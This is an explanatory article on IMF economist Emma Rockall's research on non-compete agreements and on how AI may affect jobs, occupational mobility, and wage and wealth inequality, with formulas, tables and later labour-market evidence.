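# Emma Rockall: an IMF economist's work on AI, jobs and inequality

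## Career, co-authors and publications

Emma Rockall is an economist in the Research Department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Rockall works on macroeconomics and labour, with a focus on innovation, inequality and how new technologies spread. Three papers from 2024 and 2025, all written with IMF economists, cover the likely effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on jobs, wages and wealth. An older project with Kate Reinmuth, a fellow Stanford student in economics and law, is about contracts that stop employees from moving to a competitor.

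Emma Rockall worked as an economist in Monetary Analysis, the area of the Bank of England that studies the economy for its interest-rate decisions, according to ProMarket's author page. Rockall then received a PhD in economics from Stanford University in 2025 and now works at the IMF.

Rockall began researching AI before completing the doctorate. In October 2023, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) thanked Rockall for comments in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF paper on which later work builds. Three months later, Rockall was one of eight co-authors of the IMF note on AI and the future of work, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), *Gen-AI*. Its contact list has a Stanford e-mail address for Rockall and IMF addresses for six of the other seven. *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 paper on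 how workers move between occupations, lists "Stanford University" under Rockall's name. So does *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an April 2025 paper on who gains and who loses from AI. Its acknowledgements name five Stanford economists (Nick Bloom, Pete Klenow, Chad Jones, Adrien Auclert and Chris Tonetti) and senior IMF staff, and the team presented the work at Stanford's macroeconomics workshop and at an IMF seminar.

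Slides from November 2024 by Cazzaniga and colleagues instead list all eight of the note's authors under the IMF's Research Department. But the slides use one label for the whole group, including Mauro Cazzaniga, whom the mobility paper lists at FGV, a Brazilian university. The affiliations given for each person are probably more reliable, and they consistently list Rockall at Stanford.

The project with Reinmuth goes back further still. The two first posted Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, in May 2023, and they last revised it in November 2025. The main publications are these:

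| Date | Title | Series | Rockall's co-authors | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, revised November 2025 | *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* | SSRN working paper | Reinmuth | Alphabetical |
| January 2024 | *Gen-AI* | IMF Staff Discussion Note 2024/001 | Cazzaniga, Jaumotte, Li, Melina, Panton, Pizzinelli, Tavares | Alphabetical |
| June 2024 | *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* | IMF Working Paper 24/116 | Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli, Tavares | Alphabetical |
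| April 2025 | *AI Adoption and Inequality* | IMF Working Paper 25/68 | Tavares, Pizzinelli | Rockall first, not alphabetical |

Economists often list authors alphabetically, in which case the order doesn't show who did what. Rockall appears near the end of the 2024 lists because of her surname. The names on the 2025 paper are not in alphabetical order, which usually means the first is the lead author.

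Rockall also co-wrote two smaller pieces. The first chapter of another student's Stanford thesis, *Essays in economic growth*, is joint work with Mohamad Adhami and Rockall on market power. In their model, firms charge different markups over cost, which distorts how large each firm grows, and a firm's size affects how much it gains from research. A law article, Reinmuth and Rockall, *Protect or Prevent?*, presents the evidence on employment contracts for a legal audience. Four of the 2024 IMF note's authors, but not Rockall, are among the eight who wrote a January 2026 sequel about new skills, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*.

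### Whose views the IMF papers express

The three AI papers came out in two IMF series. A Staff Discussion Note presents policy-related analysis that IMF staff are developing, and the 2024 note ends with advice to governments. A Working Paper describes research in progress. The IMF publishes both to invite comment and debate, and both carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management.

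The numbers in these papers are therefore the named economists' own, and it is wrong to report them as what "the IMF predicts." A senior economist cleared each paper for distribution (Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, cleared the 2024 note), but this only permits publication, and the disclaimer still applies. The IMF does use the work, though. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 note as one of the IMF's responses to AI.

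### The non-compete study

The AI papers are mostly about effects that had not yet happened when Rockall and the co-authors wrote them. Rockall's work with Reinmuth instead measures the effects of actual changes in state law.

A non-compete agreement is a clause in an employment contract that bars a departing worker from joining or founding a rival firm for some period. Perhaps 30 to 45 percent of private-sector workers in the United States have one. Defenders say these clauses encourage invention, because a firm will spend more on research if its staff cannot take the results to a competitor. But inventors who change jobs bring know-how, including knowledge of what has already failed, and their new employers build on it. Non-competes could therefore raise or lower innovation.

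Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, an earlier version of the paper, use differences in state law rather than comparing firms that use non-competes with firms that don't. Such a comparison would be inconclusive, because a highly inventive firm may choose the clauses because it has more to protect. Each US state decides how readily its courts will enforce a non-compete, and court rulings and new statutes sometimes change the rules. Economists call such a change a natural experiment because it alters conditions in one place and not in others, for reasons that researchers hope have little to do with the outcome under study.

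To put the legal changes on a common scale, Reinmuth and Rockall extended an existing index. It scores each state on seven questions about enforceability, weights the answers by importance, and adds them up to a maximum of 600. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1, and the average change in their sample is 0.09.

They began with one state. In March 2004 the Supreme Court of Ohio suddenly widened the circumstances in which employers could enforce a non-compete. Reinmuth and Rockall compared Ohio with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other states that stands in for an Ohio without the ruling. Patenting fell relative to the blend, and so did inventors' moves between employers within the state. They then took all 26 changes in their main sample, between 1991 and 2016, and applied a method known as difference-in-differences:

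effect = (change in patenting where the law changed) − (change in patenting where it did not)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed patenting everywhere, such as a recession. They did not use a state as a control if it had recently had a legal change of its own.

Reinmuth and Rockall report the current estimates in a ProMarket article. After a typical tightening of the law:

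- corporate patenting falls by about 14 percent within five years;
- the share of inventors who change employers falls by 31 percent after five years, and by 64 percent at firms with venture capital backing;
- the productivity of listed firms falls by about 6 percent, with a lag behind patenting;
- patenting falls by 32 percent in young technological fields, against about 13 percent in older ones.

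The patenting figure has barely changed, from 13 percent in the 2024 version to 14 percent now. The mobility figure has changed more since 2024, when it was 22 percent, so its direction seems more reliable than its exact size.

Reinmuth and Rockall find that most of the fall in patenting comes from established companies, the ones that non-competes are supposed to encourage. They find little sign that fewer new firms appear. The established companies also start to cite their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, which fits the idea that workers no longer carry knowledge from one firm to another.

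Two other explanations could undermine the result. Firms might be inventing as much as before but patenting less because they keep more inventions as trade secrets. A new manufacturing process is easier to hide than a product that anyone can buy and take apart, so a move to secrecy should reduce process patents more than product patents. Reinmuth and Rockall find no such shift. This test is indirect and would miss a move to secrecy that affected both kinds of patent equally, but the fall in productivity offers some further reassurance because it does not depend on what firms choose to patent. Alternatively, inventors might be leaving for states with looser rules, so that other states gain the innovation that one state loses. The evidence against this is more direct, since moves within the state drop and moves across state borders do not rise meaningfully.

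Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, also find that stricter enforcement leads to fewer patents and that the drop reflects a real loss of innovation. Reinmuth and Rockall report the other team's estimate as 16 to 19 percent fewer patents over ten years, with each patent weighted by how often later ones cite it. This is good support for Reinmuth and Rockall's result, but it is not wholly independent. An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, draws on state-level changes from 1991 to 2014, so the two teams are largely studying the same legal changes. They also disagree on part of the mechanism. Johnson and colleagues find that stricter enforcement raises research spending, as its defenders say, and that it holds back the formation of new businesses, where Reinmuth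 and Rockall find no significant effect.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, voted 3–2 to ban most non-competes nationwide. In *Time's up for non-compete agreements*, written while both were PhD candidates, Reinmuth and Rockall report that the agency gave "substantial weight" to their paper and a concurrent one. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The estimates give only limited support for a ban, because most of the changes in the sample tightened enforcement and the average change was modest, whereas a national ban would be a very large loosening. Reinmuth and Rockall acknowledge this limit, claiming that somewhat weaker enforcement would probably help innovation but not that a ban would maximise it.

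### Economic terms in the AI papers

Economists who study technology and work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A **task** is a unit of work that either a person or capital (such as machines or software) can do. For example, an accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers and answers colleagues' questions. Software might take over the invoices while the clerk keeps the job and does the other tasks.

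**Automation**, in the broad sense, is the transfer of tasks from people to capital. Rockall and colleagues mostly use the word for the wave of technology that took over routine tasks between 1980 and 2014, and they compare AI with that wave.

**Labour income** is what people earn by working, chiefly wages and salaries. **Capital income** is what they earn by owning things, including dividends on shares, interest, rent and a firm's profits. The two are not always easy to separate. A plumber who owns the business receives both in one sum, which is one reason Rockall and colleagues leave the self-employed out of their UK data. When software takes over a task, some of the money once paid as wages goes to the software's owners instead. This raises the capital share, which is the part of all income that goes to owners of capital.

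The **Gini coefficient** condenses the inequality of a whole population into one number, from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything. One way to compute it is to pick two people at random, note the gap between them, and average that gap over all possible pairs:

Gini = 100 × (average gap between two people) ÷ (2 × average income)

Suppose half of a country's people each earn £20,000 and the other half each earn £40,000. Two people picked at random have different incomes half the time, so the average gap is £10,000. The average income is £30,000, so the Gini is 100 × 10,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 16.7. If it later fell to 14.7, economists would report a drop of 2 percentage points.

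The Gini coefficient can be calculated for wages or for wealth, and the two results need not move together. Wages are what a household earns from work over a year, while wealth is what it owns on a given day. If top earners' salaries fall while their shares pay higher returns, the wage Gini can fall as the wealth Gini rises.

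## Which jobs AI affects, and which workers can move

Whether AI narrows or widens wage gaps depends first on whose work it affects. Rockall and her co-authors score every occupation on two measures. **AI exposure** is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities an occupation needs. **Complementarity** is the likelihood that AI will support workers in an exposed occupation rather than replace them, judged from the job's social and physical setting. Exposure alone doesn't show whether AI will help or hurt a worker. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure, but telemarketers have far more reason to worry because their complementarity is lower.

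### How the two scores work

The economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the exposure index in 2021. As Pizzinelli and colleagues explain, it links 10 applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, using crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for instance, rates 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's ten ratings add up to its own exposure, A. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

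exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

L is how common the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is there. Both weights come from O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations. An occupation therefore scores high when AI comes closest to the abilities that occupation relies on most. The score ranks occupations against each other and does not measure the percentage of a job that AI can do.

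The index predates ChatGPT, but Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) applied the same method to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* Legal services and investment firms were among the most exposed industries. Pizzinelli and colleagues find that this version and most rival measures broadly agree with the original index. The exception is a measure by Briggs and Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs, which correlates negatively with the original, but Pizzinelli and colleagues had to rebuild that measure from a written description and advise caution.

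To add complementarity, Pizzinelli and colleagues went back to O*NET. They picked 11 of its 57 "work contexts", added the preparation each job requires, and sorted these into six components:

- communication: face-to-face discussion and public speaking;
- responsibility: for results and for other people's health;
- physical conditions: outdoor work and closeness to others;
- criticality: the consequences of errors, and how freely and often the worker makes decisions;
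- routine: how unstructured the work is, and how little of it machines already do;
- skills: the education, training and experience needed.

The complementarity score, θ, is the plain average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 1. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues use it to mark down exposure:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

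Suppose two occupations both have an exposure of 0.80, but one has the lowest θ and the other has the median θ. The adjustment leaves the first at 0.80 and lowers the second by 27 percent, to about 0.58. A higher adjusted score means a greater risk of replacement.

Rockall's papers mostly use a simpler sorting. An occupation counts as highly exposed if its exposure is above the median, and as highly complementary if its θ is above the median. Cazzaniga and colleagues give three examples in the June 2024 mobility paper:

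- **Judges** have high exposure and high complementarity. AI can search legal documents quickly, but society is unlikely to let it pass sentence unsupervised.
- **Paralegals** have high exposure and low complementarity. They search and draft much the same documents, with less riding on their decisions.
- **Ballet dancers** have low exposure, and complementarity then matters little.

Studies can classify jobs near a cut-off differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues put surgeons in the low-exposure group, while the January 2024 note lists them with lawyers and judges as highly exposed, possibly because the international job classification it uses groups surgeons with other specialist doctors.

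### How many jobs are exposed, and whose

Cazzaniga and colleagues applied this sorting in the January note to employment data from more than 120 countries. About 40 percent of workers worldwide are in highly exposed occupations. The averages for each group of countries, as percentages of employment, are:

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure |
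|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Rich countries employ more professionals, managers and clerks, which explains most of the difference. They therefore have more jobs at risk and more that stand to benefit.

The note counts an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median, so about half of all occupations qualify by construction. The figure of 60 percent of jobs exposed therefore means that advanced economies employ most of their people in the upper half of the ranking. A stricter cut-off would give a smaller number, and for one chart of UK incomes the note counts only the top 30 percent of scores. Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned in 2023 that the index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, but the note led with such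 a figure three months later.

Comparisons between countries are more reliable, but they assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, as the note acknowledges. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that exposure in low-income countries is about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income ones, largely because people with the same job title do different work. The true gap is therefore probably wider than the table suggests. It is less certain that workers in poorer countries have less potential to benefit from AI. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), a working paper from the International Labour Organization, also finds less exposure to automation in developing economies, but estimates from their mix of occupations that AI could assist workers there about as much as in rich ones.

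Within countries, the January note draws on surveys from the UK, the US, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that women and college graduates are more exposed but also better placed to benefit. Pizzinelli and colleagues, using the same six countries, give the detail:

- **Sex.** In the US, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men are in highly exposed occupations. India is the exception, at 24 and 28 percent, because so many Indian women work in farming.
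- **Education.** Around 90 percent of graduates in most of the countries are in highly exposed occupations. In the UK, over 50 percent of graduates are in the high-complementarity group, against 17 percent of the least educated. The shares in the low-complementarity group are much closer, at 36 and 26 percent.
- **Age.** There is no common pattern, partly because younger generations have had more schooling. But young people in exposed jobs are more often in the low-complementarity kind.
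- **Income.** Low-complementarity jobs are spread fairly evenly from the bottom of the pay scale to the top, while high-complementarity jobs cluster near the top.

The income pattern is the main difference from earlier automation, which put middle earners most at risk. It is also an input to the note's model of inequality.

The note ends with an AI Preparedness Index, which rates countries on digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, skills and labour-market policy, and regulation and ethics. The index is meant to measure readiness to adopt AI, not to invent it. Rich countries generally score higher, and low-income countries trail in all four areas. The note therefore recommends that countries with weak infrastructure and skills fix those first, and that better-prepared ones concentrate on innovation and regulation. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing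 director Kristalina Georgieva (2026) cites the index for the claim that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

### Who moves to a safer job

These scores describe people's current jobs. A paralegal whose job disappears may become a lawyer or a shop assistant. In the June 2024 paper, Cazzaniga and colleagues look at which job changes workers made in the past.

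They use the official labour force surveys of the UK (2010 to 2019) and Brazil (2012 to 2019), which follow each household for five quarters. A worker counts as switching occupation if their detailed job code changes from one quarter to the next, even if they stay with the same employer. The team then records which of the three groups the worker left and which they joined.

On this measure, 11.9 percent of UK workers and 34 percent of Brazilian workers switch occupation each quarter. The same paper gives a yearly rate of 39 percent for Brazil, which is far lower than it would be if a third of workers made lasting moves each quarter. Many of the recorded moves are probably either short-lived or errors in coding people's jobs. Cazzaniga and colleagues checked for coding errors by using broader job categories, and Brazil still looked more mobile than the UK. They advise readers to compare groups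 of workers rather than rely on the absolute rates.

Most workers who switch jobs stay within the same group of occupations. Among Brazilian graduates who leave an exposed, low-complementarity occupation for another job, about 40 percent move to a high-complementarity occupation, 10 percent to a low-exposure one, and the remaining half to another exposed, low-complementarity job. The pattern is similar for UK graduates. Workers without a degree move down to low-exposure jobs more often, especially in Brazil, where this is true even of those who finished high school.

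In a regression that controls for age, sex and region, Brazilian workers with a degree are 11.4 percentage points more likely than those who left school earliest to switch into a high-complementarity job in a given quarter. In the UK, the difference is 2.26 points. Cazzaniga and colleagues read this as a stronger link between education and good jobs in Brazil. Some of the gap between the countries must arise because Brazilians switch jobs more often overall. The UK estimate is also hard to check, because the paper repeats Brazil's results table under the UK heading.

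Age matters as much as education. Graduates tend to move from low- to high-complementarity jobs in their twenties and thirties, and then settle. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that many low-complementarity jobs are "stepping stones", in which people learn enough to move up. If AI removes those jobs, it could harm graduates who would have moved on from them. The evidence for these moves compares people of different ages at one point in time rather than following them through their careers, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between generations. The January note shows that older workers who lose a job are less likely than younger people to be working again a year later.

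Moving up usually goes with better pay. In Brazil, workers who move from a low- to a high-complementarity exposed job have wage growth about 6.5 percentage points higher over the year than those who stay put, according to the mobility paper's appendix. Those who leave a high-complementarity job for either of the other groups have wage growth about 6 points lower. In the UK, the gain from moving up is only about 1 point, and the sample is too small to estimate it precisely. Employers tend to promote people who are already doing well, so the move itself may not account for the whole gain.

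Cazzaniga and colleagues also ask what would happen to a new worker's expected lifetime earnings if every low-complementarity exposed job vanished. The answer depends almost entirely on where the workers go (changes in percent):

| Where the workers go | Brazil, degree | UK, degree | Brazil, no degree | UK, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent unemployment | −29.3 | −24.1 | −33.6 | −28.5 |
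| Low-exposure jobs | −6.5 | −6.6 | −2.2 | −2.7 |
| High-complementarity jobs | +5.0 | +4.0 | +11.4 | +10.8 |

These are deliberately extreme cases. In a milder one, a fifth of the jobs disappear, half of the people affected never work again, and the rest find work in the other two groups, following past patterns of job moves. Lifetime earnings fall by 2 to 3 percent. A 10 percent pay rise in high-complementarity jobs would more than offset this loss on average, but graduates would get most of the benefit.

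The main doubt is whether past moves predict future ones. People made them in fairly normal times, when the jobs above them weren't changing and the jobs below them weren't disappearing. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they can't account for new occupations or government help. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) give a less encouraging, forward-looking estimate for the US in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey. They expect about 11 million workers in declining occupations to need new jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and a common barrier is that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

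### How far to trust the scores

The exposure index doesn't predict job losses, because it takes no account of what AI costs, how fast firms adopt it, or what new work it creates. According to the January note, even workers in high-complementarity jobs can lose them if they lack the skills to use AI or if their employer falls behind competitors. Higher productivity could also mean that firms need fewer of these workers.

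A deeper problem is that complementarity depends on a judgement about which work society will leave to people. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 11 work contexts themselves. They tested the choice by leaving out one component at a time and found that no single component drove the score, but this test can't show whether people will keep insisting on a human judge or doctor.

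AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal with little supervision, make that judgement harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2023. The exposure index covers "narrow" AI and excludes software that can think and act on its own, and agents fall somewhere between the two. They weaken some of the score's six components more than others. Nursing and firefighting still need someone on the spot, and a court still needs someone to answer for a wrong verdict. But long training and unstructured work look like much weaker protection if software can do an open-ended desk job without step-by-step instructions. Pizzinelli and colleagues find that criticality, responsibility and physical conditions matter most to the scores of pilots and surgeons, while economists' scores depend more on communication, skills and routine. The surgeons' score has therefore probably stayed more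 accurate than the economists'. This is an inference from how the score is built, and confirming it would require re-scoring the occupations.

Pizzinelli and colleagues anticipated the general point. They wrote that their measure could become less applicable as AI grew more accurate and people came to trust it, and they proposed a weight, w, to allow for this:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − 0.31))

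Complementarity counts in full at w = 1 and gives no protection at w = 0. Halving w would cut an oral surgeon's discount from 47 percent to about 24 percent. Varying w is a sensible reply for the adjusted index, although there is no data yet on what w should be. But w doesn't affect the better-known split of exposed jobs into 27 and 33 percent, which depends only on which side of the median an occupation falls. That split would stay the same even if society stopped caring whether a human did the work.

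### What has happened to jobs so far

In October 2026 Georgieva repeated the original 40 and 60 percent estimates, citing the January 2024 note. She wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, but that the nature of work was changing and would probably change faster. She also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent, even as demand grows for people who can use AI. These statements can both be true, because if firms hire less but keep their existing staff, job adverts fall well before total employment does.

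Something similar may be happening in the US. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the institute names AI as a possible cause.

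The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier extended the growth of 2015 to 2019 through 2026 and found a gap twice as large. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so AI can't have caused the turning point, though it may well have deepened the decline since.

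Two other studies compare more and less exposed workers directly, which is a better test than a national trend. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) measure exposure with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models rather than a theoretical score. Across 321 occupations, they find that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the most exposed ones after 2023, and that the lowest earners lost the most. They find no detectable effect on employment.

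The other study, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by how exposed their college subject is to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them started in lower-paying sectors. Rockall and her co-authors had warned about this group two years earlier in the mobility paper, and the early losses are what one would expect if the stepping-stone jobs were becoming harder to get.

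## Why AI could narrow wage gaps and widen wealth gaps

If AI lowers pay in the jobs it can do, the effect on inequality depends on who holds those jobs and what else they own. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall and colleagues argue that most people in these jobs in the UK are high earners. If AI takes over their tasks, their wages would fall closer to everyone else's. But high earners also own most of the capital, so their wealth would grow faster if AI raises the return on capital. Their wages also may not fall much, because their jobs are more often the kind that AI supports.

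AI could therefore both cut white-collar pay and enrich the owners of capital. Which effect is larger, and whether wage gaps shrink at all, are quantitative questions.

### What UK workers earn and own

The numbers are based on the Wealth and Assets Survey, which covers the incomes, savings and property of a representative sample of UK households. Rockall and colleagues use data on 28,588 working-age employees in 14,780 households, from April 2016 to March 2020. They end in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic.

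They rank occupations by AI exposure and count as exposed the highest-ranked ones that together make up 30 percent of all hours worked. They do the same for automation, using an index of how routine each job is. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in AI-exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Automation has the reverse pattern, with nearly 50 percent of the lowest-income workers exposed and fewer than 20 percent of the highest. Partners tend to have similar exposure, so pooling their incomes does little to reduce the difference.

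Wealth rises steeply with income, and so does the proportion held in risky assets, meaning company shares, corporate bonds and pensions whose value depends on investments. Poorer workers hold more of their wealth in safe assets, such as a home, cash or a pension that pays a fixed amount. The survey probably understates top earners' capital income, because it records dividends and rent but not gains on shares people haven't sold.

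Complementarity with AI rises with income up to about the 80th percentile and then levels off, so the people who could lose the most from AI are also among the most likely to become more productive with it.

### Why the return on capital rises

To estimate the size of these effects, Rockall and colleagues adapt a model from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), which studies automation in the United States. They treat each percentile of the UK income distribution as a separate sector with its own workers. Capital does some share of the tasks in each sector, and a new technology raises that share most in the sectors where the most workers are exposed to it. In this version of the model, firms always use capital for the tasks it can do, because it is about 30 percent cheaper than labour.

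When software can do more tasks, firms want more capital. In the textbook model, households respond by saving until the return on capital falls back to its original level, and in the long run workers receive the whole productivity gain. Moll and colleagues instead assume that each household has a small chance each year of losing all its wealth, 4.5 percent in the UK version. Rockall and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but it stands in for real events such as technology becoming obsolete or parents passing on only part of what they own. New savers must keep replacing the lost wealth, and they will only save more if the return is higher, so a lasting rise in demand for capital keeps the return higher.

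In the simplest version of the model, the relationship is:

return on wealth = discount rate + p × σ × net capital share

The discount rate measures how impatient households are, p is the yearly chance of losing everything, and σ measures how reluctant households are to shift spending between years. The net capital share is capital's share of income after deducting wear and tear. With the UK values of 4.5 percent for p and 2 for σ, a 10-percentage-point rise in the net capital share adds 0.9 percentage points to the return. In Moll and colleagues' own example, automation raises the US return from 6.5 to 7.2 percent.

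That looks small, but it compounds. Households that avoid a loss pull further ahead every year, and wealth becomes more concentrated.

Automation should have been pushing returns up since 1980, and Moll and colleagues estimate that what investors earn on everything they own rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points over that period. One objection is that interest rates on government debt fell, but they reply that the overall return is the relevant figure.

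### How one worker's wage changes

The wage in each sector follows from a single equation:

w = (1 − a) × (n ÷ l) × Y

Here a is the share of the sector's income that goes to capital, n is the sector's weight in the economy's output, l is the sector's labour and Y is total output. Displacement raises a, which lowers the wage. Higher productivity raises Y, which lifts every wage. Complementarity raises n, because the tasks people still do become more valuable.

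To find the new a for each sector, Rockall and colleagues take a rise in the capital share for the whole economy and divide it up according to exposure. Suppose a starts at 0.30 everywhere and the economy-wide share rises by 5.5 points. A sector with twice the average exposure, like the 90th percentile, would go to about 0.40. One with half the average, like the 10th percentile, would go to about 0.33. If total output also grows by 10.6 percent, the wages change as follows:

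| Worker | Calculation | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed, a rises to 0.40 | (0.60 ÷ 0.70) × 1.106 | −5% |
| Slightly exposed, a rises to 0.33 | (0.67 ÷ 0.70) × 1.106 | +6% |
| Not exposed, a stays at 0.30 | 1.106 | +10.6% |
| Highly exposed, and n rises by a tenth | (0.60 ÷ 0.70) × 1.1 × 1.106 | +4% |

These are illustrations, not results from the paper, but they show that an exposed worker's gains and losses are close in size. With this much growth, the worker loses only if a rises above about 0.37, and a modest amount of complementarity turns a loss into a gain.

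That gain comes partly at other workers' expense. The sector weights must add up to one, so Rockall and colleagues rescale them after raising n in the complementary sectors, which lowers the weights of other sectors. If the unexposed worker's n fell by 5 percent, the wage gain would shrink from 10.6 percent to about 5 percent.

### What the model predicts

Rockall and colleagues compare the economy before each technology with the economy once it has fully adjusted to that technology. They date automation to 1980–2014 and AI to 2014–2048.

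| Scenario | Wage Gini (points) | Wealth Gini (points) | Output | Mean wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, baseline | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +12.2% | +1.6% |

In the baseline AI scenario, low earners' wages rise and high earners' wages fall, the opposite of what automation did. For the very highest earners, extra capital income more than makes up for the lost pay. A professional whose job is exposed to AI and who has few investments would be worse off.

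In the baseline, output grows by a tenth over 34 years, but mean wages barely change because almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. With total pay nearly fixed, the wage gap narrows because pay shifts from high earners to low earners. Only the last scenario leaves every worker better off. Its wage Gini is the same as in the scenario above it because the extra productivity raises all wages by the same proportion.

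Complementarity removes most of the narrowing, and a change of −0.22 points is small enough that a different calibration could reverse it. In an earlier version of the model, wage inequality rises when complementarity is high. Those results appear in *AI* (Spilimbergo, 2025), a presentation by the deputy director of the IMF's Research Department. The model therefore supports the claim that AI would affect wages differently from automation more strongly than the claim that AI would make wages more equal.

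The wealth figures vary much less, staying within 0.3 points of each other, largely because every scenario has the same 5.5-point rise in the capital share. In this kind of model, the capital share drives the concentration of wealth. Moll and colleagues point out that any technology that raises the net capital share will increase wealth inequality. The 7-point rise in wealth inequality therefore depends mainly on whether the 5.5-point figure is right, and very little on which workers AI displaces.

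### Will AI shift as much income to capital as automation did?

Rockall and colleagues assume that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 points, the same rise they attribute to automation, so that comparing the two technologies isolates the effect of who is exposed. This is sensible for a comparison but a weak basis for a forecast, because nobody knows how far AI will raise the capital share.

They tested other values. A larger or smaller rise changes how much worse wages turn out for high earners than for low earners. Changing the cost saving from AI moves everyone's wages up or down together, so wage inequality stays the same. If the supply of capital responds less to higher returns, everyone's wages are lower and the richest gain more. The direction of the baseline result stays the same, but its size depends on the assumption.

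The historical figure may also be too high. *Uneven Growth* and the UK version both attribute the past rise in the capital share to automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise came from housing and from firms' markups over cost. To the extent that this is true of the UK, the model overstates automation's past effect, and the AI scenarios carry over the same error.

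However, the model's predictions for automation fit the change in UK wages between 1980 and 2014 fairly well, except that the lowest-paid did better than predicted. Rockall and colleagues attribute this partly to the minimum wage. Palomino and Rodríguez used a different method to study Spanish wages from 2000 to 2019 and found that the Gini would have been 21.5 percent lower without task displacement. On a Gini of 30, that is more than 6 points, so a 2-point effect from automation in the UK is not implausibly large.

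The yes-or-no cutoff at 30 percent of hours is a further simplification. It makes the economy exactly as exposed to AI as it was to automation, treats an occupation just below the cutoff as unaffected, and gives everyone in an occupation the same exposure. Rockall and colleagues call the result a first-order approximation and accept that some tasks in a well-paid job may be easy to replace while others gain from AI.

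### What if people lose their jobs?

In the model, AI takes tasks from workers but never makes anyone unemployed, which matters a lot for inequality. If everyone in a well-paid occupation takes a 7 percent pay cut, the gap between them and low earners narrows. If instead 7 in every 100 lose their jobs and the rest keep their full pay, the group's average income falls by the same amount, but those seven drop to the bottom of the income distribution.

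Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, simulate this second case using the exposure and complementarity scores from the IMF work. In their central scenario, 7 percent of workers lose their jobs, the rest get an average pay rise of 2.6 percent, and the return on capital rises by 0.4 points. Job losses are far more common in rich households than in poor ones, and rich households lose more income on average. Yet the Gini for disposable income rises in every scenario, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The rise is smallest in the scenario where only capital returns increase.

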